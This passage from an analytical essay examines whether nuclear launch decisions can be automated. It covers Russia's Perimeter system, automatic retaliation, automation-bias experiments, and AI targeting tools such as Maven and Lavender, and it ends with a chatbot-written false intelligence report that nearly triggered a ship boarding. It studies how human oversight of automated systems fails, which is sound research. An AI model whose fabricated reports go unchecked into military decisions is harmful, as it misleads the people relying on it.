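Checking the codes in a launch order is the easiest job to automate. A computer can compare two codes faster and more reliably than a tired officer. If Blair's account of remote launch is right, some Russian missiles already accept an order without a crew's check. Commanders have good reason to want the codes checked, because authentication protects their own control over the force, as Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command*.

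Faults are harder, because nobody can write a procedure for every one. After the circuit card failure of 1998, an engineer could have written a program to detect a center transmitting in the wrong time slot, but there was less reason to think of it before the first such failure. Someone has to be available to deal with surprises, but that person need not be an officer who can launch missiles. In the 2008 fire at Warren, the crew passed on the alarms and a maintenance team found the damage. Engineers at a base could monitor many silos and send out a maintenance team in the same way.

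Much the same is true of security. A Minuteman crew receives the intrusion alarms, but other people go to the silo. Cameras and drones can do more of the watching. Karakayev told a Russian newspaper in December 2025 that the Rocket Forces had more than doubled their drone fleet in a year. TASS reported that he planned to use unmanned systems for support, reconnaissance and strikes.

Truck-mounted missiles require far more human work. In exercises that rvsn.info describes, Yars crews drove up to 100 kilometers, scattered their vehicles in forests, camouflaged them and practiced fighting off saboteurs. Yars drivers train for almost three years. Russia could not easily replace these crews with today's machines, but most crew members have no part in the decision to launch.

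#### Preventing unauthorized use

Crews can prevent an unauthorized launch, but they can also attempt one. Removing them from the launch control center eliminates the risk that they will attempt one there. Locks and codes already provide much of the protection against unauthorized launches, and unlike crews, they cannot be angered, bribed or coerced.

The danger then moves to whoever controls the locks and codes. Torges, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the risk rises as fewer people or machines control a decisive share of a military force. An intruder who takes over one post in a network of independent crews still has to get past the others, but if one command post directly controls every missile, taking over that post is enough. Torges is mainly concerned with future armies of autonomous weapons, but he uses nuclear command as an existing example of very few people controlling great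 force.

According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The historical record cannot show whether any system, with or without crews, meets that standard. Even if a country had a 6 percent chance of an unauthorized launch each year, it would have about one chance in 20 of going 50 years without one. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis of the equipment and procedures, which can only cover failures that somebody has thought of.

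#### Doubting an order and answering for it

A person can doubt an order even when its codes are correct. Torges describes a range of responses in ordinary armies: questioning an order that does not fit what a unit sees, carrying out a reckless one slowly, or refusing one that is clearly unlawful. Because subordinates can do this, an error or a crime at the top does not automatically spread through the whole force. A program can check an order against rules and sensor data, but it will not reject one for a reason its designers left out.

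The designers of the Soviet early-warning satellites trusted the algorithm more than the operator. They originally planned to give an operator a visual channel for evaluating the missile situation alongside the automatic one, but later eliminated it. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that highly qualified professionals develop, repeatedly test and keep improving the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is influenced by emotion. The operator kept a smaller role. The equipment raises the threat level automatically, and the operator reports this over a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake, as Petrov did in 1983.

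Their argument is convincing for situations the professionals have foreseen. It also applies to missile crews, since a machine does not tire or panic. But the people who wrote the satellite software had far more expertise than Petrov's fellow officers, and it still misidentified sunlight as missiles. An operator can be useful without being better than the algorithm on average, by catching some of its errors without blocking too many correct warnings.

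A launch crew may not catch many mistaken orders, because its officers see little of the evidence behind an order. Staff at a division headquarters or a central command post can compare an order with other reports and call someone about it. People's ability to doubt an order is therefore a stronger reason to keep them at those posts than to keep two officers at every launch control center.

Responsibility cannot pass to a machine, because nobody can put a computer on trial or expect it to feel remorse. But a country could still hold people responsible without keeping any crews, since the leader who gave the order and the officers who sent it would remain. The claim that responsibility makes crews more careful is more relevant to safety. Karakayev and Syutkin both make a version of this claim, but neither compares crews with people who feel less responsible. The Malmstrom officers were formally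 responsible for nuclear weapons and still cheated in exams.

### The command that one division followed

Podvig retells a case from a 2003 book on nuclear command by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer. The command center of the Rocket Forces issued a preliminary command in error. One missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness, but duty officers in the others recognized the mistake and did not follow the command.

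Podvig gives neither a date nor a cause. It is puzzling that the Rocket Forces' own command center issued a preliminary command, since that requires the national leadership's authorization. The center may have transmitted something that looked like the command but lacked that authorization. The terms may also not match exactly, since Yarynich divided the steps differently.

In either case, the error left the command center, and people further down stopped most of its effects. If every division had followed such commands automatically, all of them would have raised their readiness, which is a reason to keep officers at the division level.

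How the officers knew matters a great deal. If the message lacked a code or had the wrong format, a program could have rejected it too, perhaps more consistently, since one division missed the problem. If the message was correct in form but the officers doubted it because nothing in the news or their other reports suggested a war, they were using judgment that would be much harder to automate. Podvig's short account fits both possibilities.

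The case is also weak evidence of how often officers catch such errors. Suppose there were 20 divisions, an invented number, and one failed. The observed failure rate would be 5 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. Even that range assumes each division decided alone. If the duty officers telephoned one another, or if one call from headquarters corrected most of them, the 19 correct decisions may reflect a single judgment. The case also cannot show what officers would do in a crisis, when a preliminary command would seem far more believable.

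Cases of this kind may also be a biased sample. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent", and most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Former officers may prefer to tell stories in which their colleagues behaved sensibly.

One failure among many divisions did little harm here, because the command did not tell anyone to fire. With a false launch order, one division could start a nuclear war. If each of *n* divisions independently catches a false order with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them follows it is

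1 − *q*^*n*.

If 20 divisions each independently catch 95 percent of false orders, the chance that at least one misses a false order sent to all of them is 64 percent. If each catches 99 percent, the chance is still 18 percent. Adding crews increases this risk if each can act alone. The American launch votes avoid part of this problem by requiring two crews to agree, although both could believe a false order with valid codes.

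More skeptical officers would raise *q*, but they would also be more likely to dismiss a genuine order as a mistake. Sending the launch order straight to the missiles removes that risk, but it also removes the chance that someone at a division headquarters will notice that the order is wrong.

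## Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

A decapitating strike, which kills a country's leaders and cuts their communications in the first minutes of a war, could leave hundreds of missiles intact in their silos with nobody authorized to fire them. The Soviet Union was especially vulnerable because so few people could decide to launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, this centralization could have ruled out any retaliation once the top leaders and the central command post were gone. In *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) cites the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis as saying that the leaders of this strictly hierarchical state also feared everything beneath them would collapse if they died.

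Soviet planners could try to let the leaders launch before the warheads arrived, which the pushbutton link that Blair described would have allowed. They could also make sure that somebody else could launch later, which required command posts that would survive, people inside them with the authority to act, and a way to reach the missiles. The Soviet Union worked on all of these. It dug bunkers under mountains, planned to deploy command posts in aircraft and on trains during a crisis, and built Perimeter to reach the missiles.

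### Rockets that carry a launch order

Perimeter's most unusual component is the command missile, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Once in flight, it broadcasts the launch order and the authorization codes over the missile bases for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles that receive the signal can launch even if an attack has destroyed every other link to them.

Height gives the rocket's transmitter a long range. A transmitter on a 300-meter mast has a line of sight of about 60 kilometers over flat ground. At an altitude of 1,000 kilometers, which a long-range missile can reach, the line of sight extends to about 3,400 kilometers. A few rockets could therefore cover a country as wide as Russia even if no cables or relay towers survived.

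According to Khodorkovsky, engineers built the first command missile from a silo-launched intercontinental missile, and Perimeter entered combat service in January 1985. Mobile versions followed, which would be harder for an attacker to find. Gorn used the Pioneer missile, and Sirena used the Topol. A successor that uses the Yars was due by 2025. Podvig writes that the early command missiles sent orders to missile silos, and that later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

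Podvig distinguishes Perimeter from "Dead Hand", though journalists often treat them as two names for one machine. Perimeter is one of many communication systems, and it transmits an order that somebody has already given. "Dead Hand" is a loose nickname for the Soviet and Russian procedure that allows a command post to give the order itself after losing contact with the leadership. A post could follow that procedure and send its order by ordinary radio instead of Perimeter. A living president could also use Perimeter to transmit an order if the cables were down.

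The confusion is understandable because part of the system was automatic. When Bruce Blair first revealed it publicly, with Yarynich as his source, they described how silo missiles that received a command missile's signal would launch without any action by their crews. Yarynich later made clear that people in a protected command post still had to decide whether to launch the command missiles.

### Three conditions and the officers' decision

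A command post may order retaliation by itself only if the supreme commander has authorized it in advance, the post has lost contact with the commander, and detectors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. The detectors apparently pick up seismic waves and other effects of a blast.

Each condition covers a situation in which the other two could mislead. The table applies the rule to six cases.

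| Situation | Authorized in advance? | Contact lost? | Explosions detected? | May the post launch by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications fail in peacetime | No | Yes | No | No |
| Communications fail in a crisis, after the leaders have given permission | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident on its own base | No | No | Yes | No |
| An attack arrives, but the leaders survive and stay in contact | Yes | No | Yes | No, the leaders decide |
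| A surprise attack kills the leaders before they give permission | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attack kills the leaders after they have given permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the fifth case, the leaders die before they authorize anything, and the procedure does not allow the surviving posts to retaliate, even though this is the attack the planners feared. Leaders can close this gap only by giving permission early, on the first warning or even before it. The procedure therefore makes launching less urgent but makes issuing the preliminary command more urgent.

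When all three conditions hold, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The leaders have already issued the preliminary command and their permission.
2. Equipment at the command post registers the loss of contact.
3. Detectors register nuclear explosions.
4. **Officers at the post decide whether to launch and, if so, send the order with their own codes.**
5. Command missiles take off and broadcast the order, alongside any other channels that still work.
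6. Silo missiles that have survived launch on receiving it.

The officers act at the fourth step. Before then, the machinery can only establish that they now have the authority to decide whether to launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) similarly describes a system that would automatically delegate launch authority to a lower-level official. A person must still make the decision, which for silo missiles is the last human act in the chain. Submarine and bomber crews would still have to act after it.

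### The version that the Soviet Union rejected

The original plan would have removed the fourth step. As *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes it, the supreme commander could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, before anything had exploded. The system would then run what its designers called a combat algorithm. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command missiles would take off on their own and broadcast the launch order.

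This design would have let leaders wait when they couldn't tell whether a satellite warning of an attack was true. Under launch on warning, they would have only a few minutes to decide, and they might start a war over a reflection of sunlight. With the timer running, they could wait to see whether warheads arrived and cancel it if none did. If the attack was real and killed them, the rockets would still launch.

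When the Soviet Union decided how to deploy Perimeter, it took into account the chance that nobody would be able to stop the algorithm once it was running. Leaders might know that an alarm was false and still be unable to get the stop order through, which made automatic operation potentially dangerous. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed a version of Perimeter in which this could happen.

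Some invented numbers show how quickly the danger adds up. If leaders activated the timer during ten false alarms over several decades, and the stop order failed once in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Requiring the system to detect a nuclear explosion as well would greatly reduce the risk. If the detectors gave a false reading in one of every thousand such periods, independently of the failed stop order, the risk would drop to about 0.01 percent. Public accounts differ on whether the automatic design included this safeguard. The chapter on strategic forces mentions only the missing stop order, while Podvig's 2026 post describes an automatic mode that would also need confirmation of an attack.

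Interest in fully automatic retaliation continued after the decision to leave it out of Perimeter. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the defense industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained in an internal memorandum that a proposal for it was not getting enough attention. People would stay in charge in normal times, but when nuclear war seemed imminent, the leaders would switch the system to automatic mode and officially tell the adversary that they had done so.

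The memorandum is unusually good evidence, because Belyakov oversaw the industry that would have built such a system and had no reason to lobby for something that already existed. It shows that the Soviet Union was not operating its forces this way in 1985, the year Perimeter entered service, but it can't show what happened afterwards. Khodorkovsky reports Podvig's view that there is no documentary evidence of the Soviet Perimeter ever working in a fully automatic mode. But very few documents about Soviet nuclear command have become public, so the lack of such evidence means less than it would for a better-documented country.

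### Object 1335

In September 2026 the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch, and the Dossier Center reported that Russia had revived Perimeter. The Dossier Center is an investigative group founded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin. The three outlets' reporting focused on Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals.

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) is based mostly on Russian military procurement documents. Danwatch spent many months of 2024 copying more than two million of them from a public database. Russian authorities kept trying to restrict access, so the reporters used computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The orders for Object 1335 multiplied from 2018 and included rock drills, ventilation systems designed for mines,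 and protective equipment against chemical and radioactive materials. The reporters also studied satellite images and photographs that soldiers had posted, and interviewed former soldiers from the base.

The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports that contractors bought about 20,000 metric tons of steel for the complex, which has at least 24 underground chambers and main and emergency exits about 2.5 kilometers apart in a straight line. It also reports that in 2020 alone the builders used about 361 kilometers of cable, 160 ventilation units, 30 transformers and more than 5,400 lights. Danwatch traced more than 600 kilometers of cable between 2018 and 2024, so if the total was close to 600, more than half was used in 2020.

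These records are strong evidence that Russia carried out a very large building project under the mountain, but weak evidence of what the bunker does, because a transformer or ventilation unit looks the same in any bunker. BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a Russian business-news report on the investigation, says the *Times* acknowledged that it could not confirm the exact purpose of some parts of the site. It also cites Alexander Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who considers the foreign press reports about the secret system mostly conjecture.

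The link to Perimeter comes from Russian officers who wrote about the site. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. In 2026 Khalin wrote that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

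#### "Both in automated and in automatic mode"

Khalin is a well-placed witness because, according to Khodorkovsky, he helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He published in *Veteran-Raketchik*, a newspaper for veterans of the missile forces. In his most discussed phrase, he says the upgraded system can work "*kak v avtomatizirovannom, tak i v avtomaticheskom rezhime*" (both in automated and in automatic mode).

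The phrase uses the two words that the Soviet standard of 1990 distinguished. An engineer who uses both together presumably means to contrast them, so the claim can't be attributed to careless translation. Khodorkovsky takes the phrase to mean that once the leaders have switched the system to automatic mode and the programmed conditions are met, it can retaliate without any further decision by an officer in the bunker.

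This is the most natural reading, but the quoted fragments also allow a narrower one. Silo missiles already launch without any action by their crews when they receive a command missile's signal, and an engineer could fairly call that an automatic retaliatory strike even if an officer had launched the command missile. Khalin's phrases also describe what the equipment can do, without establishing that any leader has ordered it to operate in that mode or plans to. Khalin spent years working on the system, so he also had some reason to praise its abilities in a newspaper that his former colleagues read.

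#### Podvig's replies

Podvig, whom the Dossier Center had interviewed for its story, rejected the word "reactivated" at once. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. His best evidence is a poster, found and published by the Dossier Center, on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker. According to the poster, the first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection date from 1975–1980. In 1981 surveyors measured the rock's conductivity and confirmed that radio signals could pass through it unusually well, which matters because the bunker's antennas are buried deep inside a mountain. Construction began in 1982, and the poster describes it as ongoing.

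The officers' dates fit Podvig's account, although they make the facility sound new, if it was the new control equipment that went on combat duty in 2023, inside a bunker that had been working for decades. Podvig accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade and thinks it probably expanded what the facility can do, but he sees no sign that it changed the basic principles of Russian command. He also sees no sign of paranoia in the Kremlin, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. Object 1335 is one of several reserve command posts, including airborne ones.

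Podvig next addresses Khalin's two modes, writing that the capability is not entirely new because it "existed back in the 1980s as well". This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the record. In a 2006 post about the Belyakov memorandum, which The Insider quotes, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The chapter on strategic forces from Podvig's own book also says that the automatic configuration was never deployed.

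The statements can be reconciled if Perimeter was a set of radio rockets with no role in launch decisions, while the command posts that controlled it had equipment that could have run without an officer but didn't. The same chapter speculates along similar lines that the guaranteed launch feature may have been one of the functions reserved for a superhardened command center, although it is referring to a different bunker, under Yamantau Mountain. However, Podvig cites no document for the 1980s capability, and the memorandum shows only that someone had proposed to use the forces that way. His account of the capability conflicts with the impression Khalin's gives, though the two men may be describing different parts of the same equipment.

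Podvig finally replies that the difference between the two modes matters little at this stage of the chain. He repeats his red-light argument that an officer in the mountain who always turns the key when the light comes on does the same job as a wire.

Khodorkovsky thinks keeping a person in the system matters enormously, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. How much this helps depends on what the person can check. An officer in a sealed bunker who has lost contact with Moscow can check the same detectors the machine uses and try the radio again. If another surviving post answers and reports that Moscow is intact, the officer has learned something that an automatic circuit would not take into account unless its designers had planned for it. If nobody answers, the officer has little information beyond the red light, and Podvig's argument is strongest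 in that case.

### Why an automatic threat might deter better

A serious argument supported Belyakov's proposal. The threat of nuclear retaliation is meant to prevent an attack by making it pointless. But once an attack has happened, a surviving officer gains nothing by killing millions of people in another country. The attacker might also call the bunker and promise to stop if the officer holds fire. An enemy who expects the officer not to retaliate may risk a first strike. Nobody can persuade, frighten or bribe an automatic system, so in theory a threat of automatic retaliation is more believable than one that depends on a person's resolve.

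Strategists often explain this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can see that he is the only one still able to swerve. In 1960, the American analyst Herman Kahn explored an extreme version of this idea, a "doomsday machine" that would guarantee retaliation against any attacker.

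The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it has a limited range. Let *G* be what an attacker would gain from a first strike that goes unpunished, and *L* what retaliation would cost. On average, attacking beats doing nothing only if the chance of retaliation is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the gain, this threshold is 10 percent. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Soviet officers would retaliate. An automatic system that raised that chance to 99 percent would not change the decision, because both are far above 10 percent.

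A crisis narrows the margin. If the attacker expects to be attacked anyway, doing nothing also has a cost, *C*, and the threshold rises to

(*G* + *C*) / (*G* + *L*).

If *C* is four times the gain, the threshold is 50 percent. Automatic retaliation would then matter a good deal if the attacker believed there was only a 40 percent chance that the officers would retaliate. It adds most when an enemy doubts the officers' willingness to act. If the enemy instead doubts that any missiles or radios would survive, deeper bunkers and more command missiles are a better remedy, and they leave the decision with a person.

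Some Americans want such a system too. Schwartz and Horowitz mention Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington.

#### A threat against rescuers

Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a more aggressive use of the idea. Perimeter was defensive, since it would act only after a nuclear attack. They ask what would happen if a country used automation to back up a threat it made while invading another country.

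They argue that threats like that usually fail for two reasons. A target with its own nuclear weapons can strike back, so carrying out the threat would be irrational and the target has reason to think it is a bluff. There is also a strong norm against using nuclear weapons at all. Having a computer launch the weapons could weaken both restraints, because the leader would no longer have to make the irrational and shocking choice at the time.

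They tested this with a survey experiment on members of the British parliament and the British public. Different respondents read different versions of a story, so that the researchers could trace differences in the answers to the details they had changed. In the story, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia implemented it through automation.

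The result is more interesting than an ordinary opinion poll because the respondents included parliamentarians, some of whom might have a say in such a crisis. It supports the claim that the idea of automation makes a threat more frightening, but it is weaker evidence of what a government would do. Respondents learned about the automation from the story, while a real cabinet would have only Moscow's word and whatever its intelligence services could find out. Cabinet members could also argue with one another, consult allies and look for ways to test the threat without setting it off.

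The trigger would also be far harder to build than Perimeter's. A nuclear explosion produces seismic waves and other effects that few other events produce, but no detector can register that NATO has "come to Estonia's aid". Someone would have to program a computer to tell an intervention from an exercise, a supply flight or a volunteer unit, and NATO could test the threshold in small steps. A vaguer trigger makes an accidental launch more likely and gives the target more reason to doubt that any sane government switched the system on.

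### What automatic retaliation would risk

Even Perimeter's triggers could go wrong. Ryabikhin writes that human and technical mistakes, as well as natural events, can cause technical systems to fail and lead to errors in decision-making. He links this danger to the distrust between Russia and NATO and the lack of contact between their armed forces. An automatic system would need several failures at the same time to launch by mistake, but these failures tend to occur together in a crisis. Leaders would already have given their permission because they feared an attack. If a cyberattack or conventional strikes on communications then cut off the bunker, only one condition for a launch would remain unmet.

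An explosion that isn't the start of a general attack might meet that last condition. A weapon could go off by accident in a damaged depot, or a third country could set one off. Even in a real war, an enemy might use one or two nuclear weapons against a military target and then offer to stop. Surviving officers could take any of this into account, but a program would carry out the response its designers had chosen beforehand, against targets they had also chosen, which might be in a country that had not attacked.

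Automatic retaliation is also harder to stop. No country can call back missiles in flight, but officers who are about to send the launch order can still stop if Moscow comes back on the air. An automatic system needs a stop order that gets through damaged communications, and the worse the damage, the more the system depends on that order. Making the stop order easier to send would create another weakness, because an enemy who learned to forge it could switch off the retaliation. Soviet designers faced an especially clear form of the always/never dilemma, and they gave up the automatic version.

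A government has to weigh these risks against any gain in deterrence. Suppose a crisis carries a 2 percent chance of a deliberate attack, and announcing automatic retaliation would reduce it to 1.5 percent. The country is safer only if the system's chance of launching by mistake during that crisis is below half a percent. No government could measure either the gain in deterrence or the chance of a mistake. Engineers could at least estimate the chance of a mistake by analyzing the equipment, but the gain in deterrence depends on what a few foreign leaders think.

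An enemy also has to know about the system to be deterred by it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it when an American bomber sets it off. Belyakov's memorandum avoided this mistake by proposing official notice to the adversary. Perimeter, however, went into service in secret, and the American public learned of it from Blair only in the 1990s. A secret system can still be useful to its owner, because leaders who trust that somebody will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

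An enemy that knows about the system may still doubt that it is automatic. Satellites can photograph the spoil heaps outside Kosvinsky Kamen, but they can't show whether an officer's key is connected to the circuit or bypassed. Even if Russia invited inspectors into the bunker, it could change the mode after they left. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes about the equipment, whatever its actual setting. A government could therefore get most of the benefit with little risk of an accident by announcing that its retaliation was automatic and quietly leaving an officer in charge. Its enemies can work this out too, which gives them a reason to doubt any such announcement, including a true one.

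## When a person in the loop does not change the outcome

Podvig argued that if an officer turns the key every time a red light comes on, a wire could do the same job. He was writing about retaliation from a bunker, but the objection applies to any post in the chain. A process that stops and waits for a person has a human in the loop by the strict definition, even if that person always gives the same answer and so delays the process without exercising any judgment.

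Delay alone has some value. Radars detect long-range missiles several minutes after satellites do, so if a satellite warning is false, an officer working through a checklist may still be reading when the radars find nothing. But a timer would give the same benefit. An officer is more useful than a timer only if the officer is more likely to go ahead when the machine is right than when it is wrong.

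Let *b* be the chance that an officer accepts a true warning and *a* the chance that the officer accepts a false one. The officer's acceptance multiplies the odds that the warning is true by *b*/*a*, just as a second sensor would. The figures below are invented.

| Officer | Accepts a true warning | Accepts a false warning | Effect of acceptance on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | None |
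| Refuses half of all warnings at random | 50% | 50% | None |
| Checks each warning against a good independent source | 95% | 5% | Multiplied by 19 |
| Checks, and refuses if any doubt remains | 60% | 1% | Multiplied by 60 |

The second officer is no better than a coin toss at telling false alarms from real warnings, although refusing often may make the officer look independent. The fourth stops the most false alarms but also blocks four in ten real warnings, which a country that relies on launch on warning would be unlikely to accept.

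### Automation bias in experiments

The best-known reason people go along with a machine is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds per round.

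In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been tested extensively and others that testing was still under way.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. However, very few participants were experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered the study's questions about AI correctly.

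In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| Result | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds analyzed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
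| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Both groups scored about the same on a general measure of trust in AI, so the cadets did not simply dislike machines. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the matched public group barely responded to that information.

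Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were much better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent adjust for practice scores, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, in 2022, when AI tools were far less familiar.

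The last row seems to show that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe looking only at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about

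236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The study counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and then received correct advice had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the program from confidence in one's own answer.

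#### From cadets to nuclear crews

The cadets were volunteers who spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a little course credit. They worked alone, and nothing happened if they were wrong. Warning officers have specialist training, work in teams and can telephone the people who run the sensors, all of which should help them catch a machine's mistakes.

Other differences may make nuclear crews more vulnerable. The AI adviser in the experiment was wrong about half the time, so an attentive participant could become suspicious of it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The equipment that checks a launch order's codes presumably works almost every time, so a crew that has never seen it fail has little reason to question it.

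Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so warning officers may be more likely to dismiss a true warning than to believe a false one, at least in peacetime.

The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice. It did not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, as an officer would have to if a fault disabled part of the warning network. The results are decent evidence that some groups resist bad advice better than others and that training might help, but they do not provide an error rate for a missile crew or a president.

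### Pressures outside the person's head

Even someone with no automation bias may have no choice but to agree with the machine. A launch crew sees none of the evidence behind an order, so it can check the order only against a general sense of whether war is likely.

Lack of time has a similar effect. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball warned that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans that support them. The plans matter because a president with a few minutes to decide can only choose among options that others have prepared. If a program selected those options and nobody examined them properly, the program would limit what the president could choose.

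Recent conventional warfare shows how speed can reduce the attention each decision gets. The American military's Maven Smart System uses AI to combine data and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it allowed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Maven made it possible for American forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

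One of those targets was an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and outdated data in the system was the likely cause. According to The Decoder, the military had missed a note that the site was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Maven's exact part in the error remains in dispute, but the people responsible for approving targets did not act on the note, which should have stopped the strike.

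Rules can also require people to agree with the machine, as Strategic Air Command's rules for alerting its bombers did in June 1980. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this problem from automation bias. They argue that if standard procedures require operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault.

The distinction affects how to read reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, even though it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better operator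 training would have changed little.

Drills can build the same habit. If every exercise ends with a valid order and a successful launch, crews become quick at checking codes and turning keys but never practice stopping. An instructor who grades them on speed also teaches them that pausing is a mistake.

An officer who hesitates may also be punished. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and later discharged him. This is only one case, but other trainees could easily conclude from it that asking such questions is risky.

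Psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people tend to blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for harm caused by action. This may press officers to accept a machine's recommendation. Letting it go through can feel like inaction, while overruling it is a visible act by a particular officer, as Petrov's telephone call was.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

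In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. That September, the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that a chatbot had produced the error.

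According to the longest published extracts, in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. Officials did not "dig deeper" into the report until just before the planned operation. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used AI to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. The officials then called off the boarding.

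CNN's account therefore establishes the stage at which the error was caught, but identifies the people who caught it only as "officials". Keating points out that it also doesn't explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. That appears to be a misreading, because CNN says the analyst wrote the report and others found the mistake.

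In *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, the weakest of the published accounts, the blogger Brittiney V (2026) writes that the analyst used AI a second time to format the chatbot's conclusion as a standard intelligence report. This would help explain why so many people believed the report, because officers who received it would have had good reason to assume it had gone through the usual checks.

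Several people were in the loop. An analyst wrote the report, others distributed it, and commanders planned an operation around it. If each relied on the person before, their approvals added no evidence about the cargo. The officials' check worked because they looked at where the claim had come from.

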